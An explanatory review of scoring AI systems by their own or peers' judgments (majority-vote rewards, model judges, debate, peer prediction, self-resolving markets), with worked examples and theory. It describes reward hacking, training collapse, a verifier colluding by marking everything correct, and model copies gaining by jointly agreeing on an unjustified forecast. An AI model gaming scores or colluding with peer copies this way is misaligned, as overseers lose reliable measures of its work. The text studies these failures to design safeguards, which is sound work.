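# AI systems scored by their own or their peers' judgments: collapse, collusion, drift and safeguards

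## What it means to be scored by one's own or one's peers' judgments

Self-referential scoring computes a participant's score from its own judgments or those of its peers. Examples include rewarding a language model for agreeing with its own most common answer, having a model mark its own essays, and running a self-resolving market, which is a prediction market that pays out based on its own later prices or forecasts instead of an observed event. The alternative is to score against ground truth, which is the correct answer or outcome, established independently of the participants. AI developers use self-referential scoring to train and rank models on tasks that have no answer key. Economists faced this problem earlier, when they looked for ways to pay people for opinions that nobody could check.

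### One question, sixteen answers

The number 100!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100, ends in 24 zeros. Each final zero needs a factor of 5 and a factor of 2, and there are more than enough 2s. Twenty of the hundred numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those (25, 50, 75 and 100) contain a second 5, which makes 24. Anyone who overlooks the second 5s will get 20. Suppose a language model tries to count the zeros sixteen times, with some randomness in each attempt, and answers 20 nine times, 24 five times and 21 twice. These counts are made up, and current models can answer the question easily, but the example is enough to show how the schemes differ.

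An answer key gives 1 point to the five attempts that reached 24 and 0 to the other eleven. The majority-vote reward gives 1 point to every attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest, so the nine attempts that wrongly answered 20 get 1 point each and the correct ones get none. Here 20 has become a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.

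The model can also be prompted to write a grade for each of its own solutions, say from 0 to 5, which becomes the score. A model whose grades are used this way is called the judge, whether it grades its own answers or another model's. A tidy solution with the wrong answer, 20, may well earn a 4 while a muddled one with the correct answer, 24, earns only a 3, because a model that overlooked the extra fives when solving the problem can overlook them again when grading. Using a different model as the judge helps if that model makes different mistakes.

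In a debate, a critic attacks the solver's answer before a judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a judge model vote eight times on each exchange and rewarded each side with its share of the votes. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Suppose the question is how many zeros 100! ends in, and the solver answers 20. The critic need only point out that multiples of 25 contribute an extra factor of 5, and a judge that would not have found the error may still recognise it. But the critic would get the same reward for persuading the judge to reject the correct answer, 24.

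A majority vote among a real model's own responses sometimes rejects a correct answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 responses per question from each of three open models on 150 competition questions. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in 87.7% of cases. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was present but outvoted 43% of the time.

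The usual argument for trusting a majority, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, assumes that each of $N$ attempts is right independently with probability $p$ above one half. The chance that most of them are right is then

$$\sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k},$$

which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. With $p = 0.6$ it is about 79% for 15 attempts and 98% for 101. On the question about zeros the model is more likely to write 20 than 24, and the arithmetic runs the other way: more attempts only make the wrong majority more certain.

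### How a score changes a model

A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a question. The reward is the number a scorer gives to one answer. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable. GRPO, a widely used version described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

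For the sixteen attempts, the answer key gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong one −0.67. The majority vote gives each 20 an advantage of +0.88 and everything else, including all five correct answers, −1.13, so a single step moves the model towards 20, the wrong answer. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that this formula has the awkward property of rewarding each majority answer more when fewer attempts agree. If a fraction $f$ of the attempts gives the majority answer, each of them receives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. Had only four of the sixteen attempts agreed on 20 and the rest scattered, each of the four would have received +1.73.

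Some methods train the model on preference pairs instead of numerical rewards. A pair is two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In self-rewarding training, the model grades several of its own answers in writing, and the answers with the highest and lowest grades form the pair.

### Who judges, and whether the judge changes

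Most of what can go wrong with a scoring scheme depends on who supplies the judgment and whether the judge changes during training.

| Scheme | Who supplies the judgment | Does the judge change? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, program run, proof checker | A source outside the participants | No |
| Majority vote, recomputed at each step | The policy's current answers | Yes, with every update |
| Majority vote, fixed before training | The untrained model's answers | No |
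| Self-rewarding training | The policy's own written grades | Yes, unless a saved copy does the grading |
| Grading by another model | A separate judge | Usually not, though some systems train both |
| Debate | A judge that reads both sides | Not in the runs of Kenton and colleagues |
| Peer prediction | Other people's or models' reports | Yes, if the peers learn too |
| Self-resolving market | The traders' later prices or forecasts | Yes, as traders adapt |

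The two rows on majority voting show why the second column is not enough. In the training loop of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the current model answers a batch of questions, its most common answers become the pseudo-labels, and the updated model then produces the pseudo-labels for the next batch. An update that makes the answer 20 more frequent also makes it more likely to win the next vote. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, instead took the vote once, from the untrained model, so training cannot change the result, though it can be just as wrong at the start.

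Papers use the word "external" differently, which causes some confusion. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reserve it for rewards that come from a body of text or from a computation, such as running a program. *JURY-RL* (2026) applies it to a separate model acting as judge, which makes a model less likely to confirm its own answers but introduces the judge's biases and sensitivity to the wording of its instructions. Such a judge is external to the policy, but its verdict is still a peer's opinion. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the judgments being scored, such as a proof checker, a program run or an expert label. Even then, as Ma and Zhang note, a program that runs successfully may solve the wrong problem.

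### Honest reports and equilibria

One idea needed for markets and payment schemes is the proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect the highest score from stating the probability they really hold. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave probability $q$ to what then happened scores $\ln q$. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and says so expects a score of $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3$, or about −0.61. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the expected score to about −0.76. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is $p$ but reports $q$, the expected score is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = p$.

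All of this assumes that someone observes the weather. If a forecast is scored against another forecaster's report instead, the rule rewards an honest prediction of that report, and this prediction tracks the weather only as well as the report does.

An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing behaviour alone. Suppose two graders each earn a dollar whenever their verdicts match. Careful, honest grading can be an equilibrium, but so can writing "correct" on everything, which takes no effort and matches every time if both graders do it. The second equilibrium is called uninformative because everyone gives the same report whatever they know. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a report by how well it predicts the reports of other people or models. It was developed largely to make honest reporting earn more than uninformative equilibria.

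### Why anyone scores this way

The most obvious reason to score AI systems by their own or their peers' judgments is cost. Every new training task with an answer key needs its own answer or test, and Yang and colleagues note that these are expensive in expert fields. For open-ended work such as creative writing, there may be several good responses, and two competent people can grade the same one differently, so spending more money does not produce a reliable answer key.

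A harder problem arises when models do tasks that their overseers cannot check. He and colleagues expect reliable ground truth to become increasingly infeasible to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) presents peer prediction as a response to the lack of ground truth. Kenton and colleagues simulated the problem by using a judge model smaller than the policy, to represent a future in which last year's model supervises the training of the next.

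*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that model judges also agree with people about 80% of the time and treats that figure as the justification for using them. It also lists their known biases towards answers in a certain position, long answers, and the judge's own output (self-preference). Whether the other 20% of judgments are scattered or lean one way is more important, and the average doesn't show this.

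### Collapse, collusion and drift

In collapse, a model's answers stop depending on the question while its self-assigned score stays high or rises. A model that answered 20 to every question would earn a perfect majority-vote reward. Someone watching only the training reward would see success, and would need an answer key to detect the fall in accuracy. He and colleagues observed this split between reward and accuracy, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a sharp spike in reward followed by worse performance in a small model trained on science questions. Reading the model's reasoning may not help much, because it can remain largely orderly after collapse, as *Co-rewarding* (2025) found. That paper suggests that the models had learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the final-answer box.

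Collusion means that participants support each other's scores at the expense of accuracy. They may have agreed to do so, or they may have learned to do so in training. The result is approval rates that the quality of the work cannot explain. Yang and colleagues describe how, in SPELL, a system with a responder and a verifier, the verifier could end up labelling every response correct if it learned only from its own majority verdicts. Its developers limited the problem by testing changes to the verifier on questions with checkable answers.

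In drift, which is slower, the judge's standard or the behaviour it rewards gradually moves away from what was intended, though no single step looks wrong. Re-scoring old work reveals it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving versions of the model and scoring them with different versions of the judge under identical conditions. If the same saved model gets a different score, the judge has changed. Measuring change in the model requires keeping the judge fixed.

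Drift can still occur when the judge is fixed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a chain of programs in which each program replaces the last only if it does better on a check with a limited computing budget. Every replacement passes, and the score on this check rises from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. A check with a larger budget detects the decline.

All three can involve reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing better at the task the score was meant to measure. They differ from ordinary errors, which point in different directions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the updates that different rewards would produce from the same model responses. Flipping up to 30% of the answer key's marks at random left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which marked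 the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, destroyed it. The second case is shared error, a mistake that recurs in the same direction across questions or models, so that averaging does not remove it.

Training can turn such a mistake into learned behaviour. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that a biased judge used once gives a wrong score, but training a system to satisfy that judge pushes the system in the wrong direction. In one of its cases, a mislabelled example led an automatic optimiser to delete the tax-compliance rules from an agent's instructions, and the agent's score went up. In a subtler case, Yue and Vance found that a strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had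 been able to answer before, although none of those questions were in the training data. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss.

### What theory, experiments and records can show

Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, so it is only as useful as those assumptions are realistic. For example, He et al. prove that majority-vote training drives a model towards certainty in its first majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes during training. Experiments with people can isolate the effect of an incentive, because the experimenter knows the truth and can change only the payment rule. However, the payments are usually small and the sessions short.

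Training runs show how a score changes over thousands of updates. The most informative runs withhold an answer key from training and use it only for measurement. Kenton and colleagues did this to track the solver's accuracy and how well the judge's verdicts matched the key. The best evidence therefore comes from mathematics and similar subjects, but the schemes are meant for tasks that have no answer key, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to those tasks.

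Testing a judge costs less than training a model on its verdicts. Researchers give the judge answers of known quality and measure how its verdicts change with the answers' order, length or authorship. These tests can detect and measure a bias, but they can't show how much a model in training would exploit it. Records of deployed systems involve real money, long periods and participants with reasons to cheat, all of which laboratory studies lack. However, these records seldom include a comparison group, and in the disputes that matter most, nobody may ever have learned the truth.

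## Theory of paying people to agree

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average preferences of all the entrants, whether or not those faces were the prettiest. A sensible entrant would ignore her own taste and pick the faces she expected other people to pick, while they did the same. Keynes wrote that investors spend their effort "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

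We cannot predict how people will play such a game just by finding its equilibrium. *Guessing Games* (Sethi, 2026) describes experiments by the economist Rosemarie Nagel in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to half the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. In practice the winning number is often in the high teens, and a player who chose 0 would probably lose. Most schemes that pay people to agree have several equilibria, so it is even harder to predict what participants will do.

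### Output agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 for a computer game in which two strangers labelled the same picture. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. Few partners will know the species, so the player does better to type "lynx", and the person collecting the labels never learns the more precise answer.

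A numerical example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose 80% of items are good, and each rater forms a private impression, or signal, that is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of other raters' errors. Out of 100 items, a rater will see 38 as bad: 24 good items that she misjudges and 14 bad ones that she judges correctly. An item that looks bad to her therefore still has a 63% chance of being good. The probability that an honest peer says "bad" about it is

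$$0.632\times 0.3+0.368\times 0.7=0.447,$$

and the probability that the peer says "good" is 0.553. The rater earns more by saying "good", although she saw "bad".

Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium here. It would be one if between 30% and 70% of the items were good, because an honest peer would then be more likely than not to report the same signal the rater saw. Even then, raters would earn more if they all said "good" every time, because they would always agree, while honest raters agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). The scheme also loses the most useful reports, since raters are usually hired to find the uncommon bad items.

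### Subtracting agreement on different items

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction in 2013 that needs each rater to judge several items. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), write the payment for an item that both raters judged as

$$\mathbf{1}[r_1=r_2]-\sum_i h_{1,i}\,h_{2,i}.$$

The first term is 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $h_{1,i}$ is the fraction of rater 1's other items that received grade $i$, and $h_{2,i}$ is the same for rater 2. The sum estimates how often the two raters would match if they were judging different items.

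Honest raters in the example say "good" 62% of the time and "bad" 38%, so they match on different items with probability $0.62^2+0.38^2=0.529$. They match on the same item with probability 0.58, so their score is $0.58-0.529$, or about 0.05. Raters who say "good" whatever the item match every time on both the same item and different items, so the correction removes their whole reward and they score $1-1=0$.

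It also removes the pressure on the rater who saw "bad" to say "good". Saying "bad" gives her a 0.447 chance of a match, against 0.38 on an unrelated item, a gain of 0.067. Saying "good" gives her 0.553 against 0.62, a loss of 0.067. "Bad" is still less likely to match, but the payment no longer penalises her for giving a rare answer.

Random answers also score zero on average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls a strategy uninformative if its reports do not depend on the signal, which includes answering at random in the usual proportions. In the terms of *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), two raters who answer this way produce a joint probability table equal to the product of their separate frequencies, and a good payment rule gives such tables low rewards.

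With two possible grades and positively correlated signals, honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and scores higher than any other combination of strategies, except that raters who all swap "good" and "bad" score the same. But the proof covers only strategies based on the intended signal. Suppose half the items are long, and every rater grades the long ones "good" and the short ones "bad". Their grades always match on the same item and match half the time on different items, so they score 0.5, about ten times the honest score. Subtracting the match rate on different items removes agreement that is unrelated to the item, but it leaves in agreement based on length as well as agreement based on quality.

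### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the original peer-prediction method in 2005. It works on a single item, but the organiser must know the prior, meaning how common good items are and how reliable the signals are. Each rater reports a signal, and the organiser converts it into a forecast of what a randomly chosen peer will say, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the peer's actual report (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*).

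In the example, a report of "good" becomes a forecast that the peer will say "good" with probability 0.661, and a report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 0.553. The logarithmic rule then gives these payments, to which the organiser can add a constant to keep them positive:

| | Peer says "good" | Peer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater says "good" | −0.41 | −1.08 |
| Rater says "bad" | −0.59 | −0.80 |

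If the peer is honest, a rater who saw "bad" expects −0.69 from saying "bad" and −0.71 from saying "good". Honesty is now an equilibrium, though the margin is small. Both uninformative equilibria remain, because the best reply is "good" if everyone else always says "good", and "bad" if everyone else always says "bad". Raters who all say "good" earn −0.41 each, which is more than the −0.66 that honest raters average.

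Kong and colleagues show that, when there are two possible signals, an organiser can choose the scoring rule and modify the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. For this to work, the organiser must know the prior, and one signal must be more common than the other, since otherwise lying and honesty would look the same. Lehmann thinks organisers will rarely know the prior or how people update on their signals.

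Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) obtains the missing information from the respondents by asking each of them two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? A respondent who gives answer $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+w\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the actual share of people who gave answer $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, and $w$ is a weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

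Suppose a large crowd of honest raters judges a bad item. 70% say "bad", but on average they predicted only 41%, so that answer scores $\ln(0.70/0.41)$, or 0.53. On a good item, "bad" is less common than predicted and scores −0.20. A rater who saw "bad" thinks the item is probably good, yet she expects +0.07 from the first term if she says "bad" and −0.17 if she says "good". Having seen "bad", she expects it to be more common than other raters do, so she expects the crowd's average prediction to be too low.

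The uninformative equilibrium also exists here. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, actual and predicted shares are equal and both terms are zero. The first term averages 0.047 for honest raters in the example, so they score higher than unanimous ones if $w$ is below 1. At $w=1$ the scores always sum to zero across the crowd, so honest raters score no higher on average than unanimous ones. Swapping the labels again scores as well as honesty. Kong and colleagues point out that Prelec's guarantee also needs an infinite crowd. In practice, as Lehmann notes, testing a prediction that one reviewer in sixteen will recommend publication takes at least sixteen reviewers. Later versions of the method work with two or three.

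### A market that pays out on its last forecast

All the schemes so far collect separate reports and leave somebody else to combine them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that collects and combines forecasts without ever observing the outcome. For a yes-or-no question it runs as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal, sees every earlier forecast, and announces a probability once.
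2. After each forecast, the market ends with probability $\alpha$.
3. When it ends, the last forecast becomes the reference. Everyone except the last $k$ forecasters receives a payment for moving the market's forecast towards it.
4. The last $k$ forecasters receive a flat fee.

The payment measures improvement in cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score averaged over the reference probabilities. If the reference gives probability $r$ to "yes", a forecaster who moves the market from $q_{\text{old}}$ to $q_{\text{new}}$ earns

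$$r\ln\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{old}}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}}.$$

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. For about $T$ forecasters to earn scored payments, the organiser sets $\alpha=1/(T+k)$. With $T=40$ and $k=10$, $\alpha$ is 2% and each forecaster who arrives has an 18% chance of being among the last ten.

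The gap of $k$ forecasters is needed because forecasters can mislead whoever comes just after them. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50%, the first forecaster's signal will lead to a belief of either 49% or 99%, and the second forecaster has almost no information. Suppose the first forecaster ends up at 49%. An honest report scores about −0.69, measured by cross-entropy against the second forecast. If the first forecaster lies and reports 99%, the second believes it and repeats it, and the score is about −0.06. Agreement on a near-certainty scores higher than agreement on an even chance, so forecasters have a reason to exaggerate and thereby shift the forecast they are scored against.

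With enough independent signals between a forecaster and the reference, a lie has little effect on the last forecast. The paper proves that a forecaster's power to shift her own expectation of the reference, in either direction, is at most

$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k,$$

where $\eta$ is the lowest probability of any signal and $\delta$ measures how informative the least informative participant is. For signals that are right 70% of the time, whichever the outcome, 45 further forecasters bring this limit below one percentage point. For signals that are right 60% of the time it takes 149. These are sufficient numbers, and fewer may do.

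The main theorem is that, if $k$ is large enough, honest forecasting by everyone, together with the belief that everyone else is honest, is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Anyone who departs from it alone expects to lose, and beliefs follow from the evidence at every stage. The theorem assumes that:

- all participants are rational and indifferent to risk, and know this about each other;
- they share a common prior;
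- different signals lead to different forecasts, so later participants can work out what earlier ones saw;
- signals are independent once the outcome is given;
- every participant has at least some minimum of information, and no single signal is overwhelming.

Everyone repeating the same forecast is an equilibrium, but an unattractive one, because nobody improves on the forecast before and all but the first forecaster earn nothing. A badly chosen reference creates a worse problem. If each forecaster's reference is the person a fixed even number of places later, people can alternate between 0% and 100%, each contradicting the previous forecast and matching the reference, and the formula pays them infinite amounts. Using one final reference for everybody prevents this, but *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that it also makes the last trader extremely powerful, and says such a market would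 probably be difficult to run if anyone could join.

### Copies of one model as participants

A developer could fill this market with copies of a language model at little cost. The common-prior assumption may be easier to satisfy with these copies than with people, because the copies start from the same weights. Lehmann notes that published survey data often show people with very different priors. Markets that mix different models lose this advantage, although *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* replaces the common prior with a limit on how far participants' expectations of one another may differ.

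Rationality is harder to judge. A model maximises its expected payment only if training or instructions make it do so. The theorem also assumes that each participant cares only about its own payment, which is not true of copies that a developer trains on their total reward. Successive payments in this market partly cancel when added together, so the scored forecasters' total depends only on the market's starting forecast, their last forecast and the reference. If honest copies move from 50% to a justified 80%, they earn 0.19 between them. If the first copy says 99% and the rest repeat it, they earn 0.64. No copy gains by deviating alone from the honest equilibrium, but a group that shares its winnings earns more by agreeing on an unjustified 99%.

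Later traders may also be unable to infer earlier traders' signals from their forecasts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model traders nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0. When weak and strong evidence lead to nearly the same number, later traders cannot tell which an earlier trader had.

The assumption that fails most clearly is independence. Begin and colleagues had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, trade on two-option questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. With $N$ forecasters and an error correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

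$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which gives 1.4 for ten copies and can never exceed $1/\rho$, also about 1.4. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40, no better than the 70% of one copy working alone. Some correlation is to be expected, since people also tend to fail on the same hard questions, and questions about misconceptions may exaggerate it. The study covered only open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But training itself raised the figure. In the Tulu 3 models, training on preference pairs took the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

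*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents carrying out tasks. Two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The pattern held when neither agent saw the other's output, so the agents were not simply passing on their mistakes.

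Correlation harms the self-resolving market in two ways. First, the $k$ forecasters who should dilute the effect of a lie no longer do so. As a rough guide, replacing 45 independent signals with the equivalent of 1.4 raises the limit on a forecaster's influence from one percentage point to about 42. Second, later traders count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose ten copies read the same document, which points to "yes" and is right 70% of the time. Starting from 50%, the forecast should be 70%. A trader who treats them as ten independent sources multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times and arrives at 99.98%. All ten may have reported honestly, and the payments will reward them for being close to a reference that shares their mistake.

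Using different models makes errors less correlated, but not independent. Begin and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.40 between model families, which makes ten forecasters worth 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the failures of two agents remained strongly associated when their models came from different companies. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reduces the weight of agents that share a base model, so that each such group counts as roughly one vote. That prevents a false majority but adds no new information. The theorem needs participants with separate evidence, such as different documents or experiments, which more copies of a model do not provide.

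Even when participants are independent, large markets weaken the incentive to gather evidence, because each new signal adds less to the information the market already reflects. An honest forecaster with a signal that is right 70% of the time expects to earn 0.082 if the market stands at 50%, but only 0.003 if it already stands at 99%. Late arrivals therefore have little reason to gather evidence if doing so takes money or effort. Della Penna (2026) proves a related result in *Beyond Self-Resolution* for a family of markets in which participants' information overlaps. If payments depend on the shared final record, the advantage of honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows, but it stays constant if each participant is scored against a record that excludes their own report. Della Penna adds that this separation does not solve collusion or correlation between peers.

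### Which equilibrium learning agents reach

People and models usually arrive at a strategy by trial and error, so the existence of an honest equilibrium matters only if learning leads to it. Shnayder and colleagues studied this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that earn more than average spread. If a share $x_k$ of the population uses strategy $k$, with expected payoff $U_k$, and the average payoff is $A$, then

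$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=x_k\,(U_k-A).$$

Reinforcement learning works similarly when it makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The set of starting populations that end up honest is called honesty's basin of attraction.

The rater example shows how much the basins differ. Suppose the population contains only honest raters and raters who always say "good":

| Payment rule | Payoff if all are honest | Payoff if all say "good" | Initial honest share needed for honesty to spread |
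|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.58 | 1.00 | No share is enough |
| Peer prediction, logarithmic rule | −0.66 | −0.41 | More than 88% |
| Multi-task correction | 0.05 | 0 | Any share above zero |

Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but a population in which four-fifths of the raters are honest would still slide towards "always good".

The simulations by Shnayder and colleagues gave similar results with more strategies. Under output agreement, populations in which at least half the raters started out honest could still end up giving the same answer to everything. A 2009 design by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings removes the simplest uninformative equilibria by paying nothing for unanimous reports, but populations still settled very close to unanimity. With the multi-task correction and two possible grades, honest reporting prevailed from every starting mix of honest raters and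 raters who always gave the same grade.

With three or more grades, raters can also merge neighbouring grades, which loses detail but increases agreement. When two grades were easy to confuse, almost every population merged them under the plain multi-task rule. A refinement called correlated agreement also gives credit for pairs of different grades that tend to occur together. Under that rule, merging and full honesty earned the same payoff, and populations favoured honesty only because the researchers subtracted a tiny amount from the payoff of every other informed strategy.

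To test the rules under realistic conditions, they fitted models to 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses and tried 100 random starting populations on each of 104 questions. Correlated agreement was among the rules that most reliably led populations to honesty. A rival rule did comparably well with an unlimited number of peers per assignment, but less well with three, a typical number in such courses. The grades students gave were taken as their true impressions, and the learning was simulated without students.

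The simulations also assigned no cost to the effort of looking at an item, which matters a lot when honest raters earn so little. If looking costs 0.02 per item in the rater example, honesty under the multi-task correction spreads only when more than 39% of raters are already honest. Below that share, always saying "good" earns more. An organiser can raise the payments until 0.02 is negligible, or check some items at random.

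Replicator dynamics does not account for participants that are copies of one model. An equilibrium protects against participants who change alone, but one update to shared weights changes every copy. The majority-vote reward is also closer to output agreement than to any of the later schemes, because it rewards a sample for matching the others and subtracts nothing for matches that would have occurred on a different question.

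## Theory of training a model on its own majority vote

A majority vote among a model's own answers adds no information about correctness beyond what the answers already contain. Training on such votes still improves accuracy for a time, but longer training can destroy it. Three theoretical accounts from 2026 explain different parts of this. He and colleagues track a single question through training and show why the model becomes certain of its first majority answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, tracks many questions at once and shows how a model can come to give them all the same answer. Wilson and colleagues compare a single update based on votes with the update an answer key would have produced, and show why wrong votes often do little harm.

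### Sharpening a single question

Suppose a model gives the majority answer to a question with probability $p$. He and colleagues analyse training that maximises the expected majority-vote reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If a round of training reaches the best policy for that round's reward, the probability becomes

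$$p \;\to\; \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds on the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta=1$ and the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the odds on that answer start at 1.5 to 1 and grow by a factor of 2.72 with each update, so its probability rises to about 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If the right answer had the other 40%, it falls to about 3%. A right answer that started at 60% would rise the same way, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

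The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update makes some progress. Under these assumptions, $p$ approaches 1. Solutions that end in the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probabilities of all other solutions fall to zero. With full updates at $\beta=1$, $1-p$ eventually shrinks by 63% a round. Real training is slower because it takes partial steps. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the full update, $1-p$ eventually shrinks by about 6% a step.

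The penalty does not stop this, because the analysis measures it from the current policy, which changes every round. If the analysis measured it from the original model, the wrong answer in the example would rise to 80% and stay there. Even then, a weaker penalty ($\beta=0.1$) would let it rise to 99.997%. The ordinary training runs in the paper used no penalty.

Assuming a stable majority is reasonable when the vote is large. He et al. trained a model on four questions separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. On each question, the answer that led at the start never lost its lead, and its share of attempts grew from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. But the paper usually uses eight attempts per vote. With eight, a right answer that the model gives 40% of the time beats a wrong one it gives 60% of the time in 29% of votes, if ties are broken at random, so lucky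 early votes could change which answer the model ends up preferring. Such reversals seem uncommon. When the same team trained on 25 questions one at a time, using a closely related reward for confidence, the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

### Using confidence as the reward

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a model that scores each response without a vote, by the logarithm of the probability it gives that response. The most likely response therefore scores highest. In the notation above, a full update raises every response's probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so if two responses start at 60% and 40%, the more common one rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three updates.

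This reward applies to a whole written response, while a vote counts only final answers, so training can make a model less accurate even when its majority answer is right. Suppose a model writes the right answer, 24, in six different ways with a probability of 10% each, and the wrong answer, 20, in two ways with a probability of 20% each. A vote favours 24 by 60% to 40%. But squaring each response's probability favours the two most common responses, both of which are wrong, so the probability of 24 falls to 43% after one update and 16% after two.

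Fu and colleagues prove two results about this kind of training. Both use a quantity $\kappa$, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. $\kappa$ can be very large for long responses. If a response has 100 tokens (pieces of words), each with a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.003%, and $\kappa$ is near 38,000.

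In the hardest cases, a single round of training with $n$ samples, by any method, leaves the model giving its most likely response a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, and $\kappa_0$ is larger when the starting model spreads its probability more widely. A model that spreads its probability widely therefore needs many samples to make this share small.

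The other result covers $T$ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite response has a probability of $1-\epsilon$ or less is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\epsilon}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;r^{-(T-1)/2}\right],\qquad r=1+\sqrt{cn}.$$

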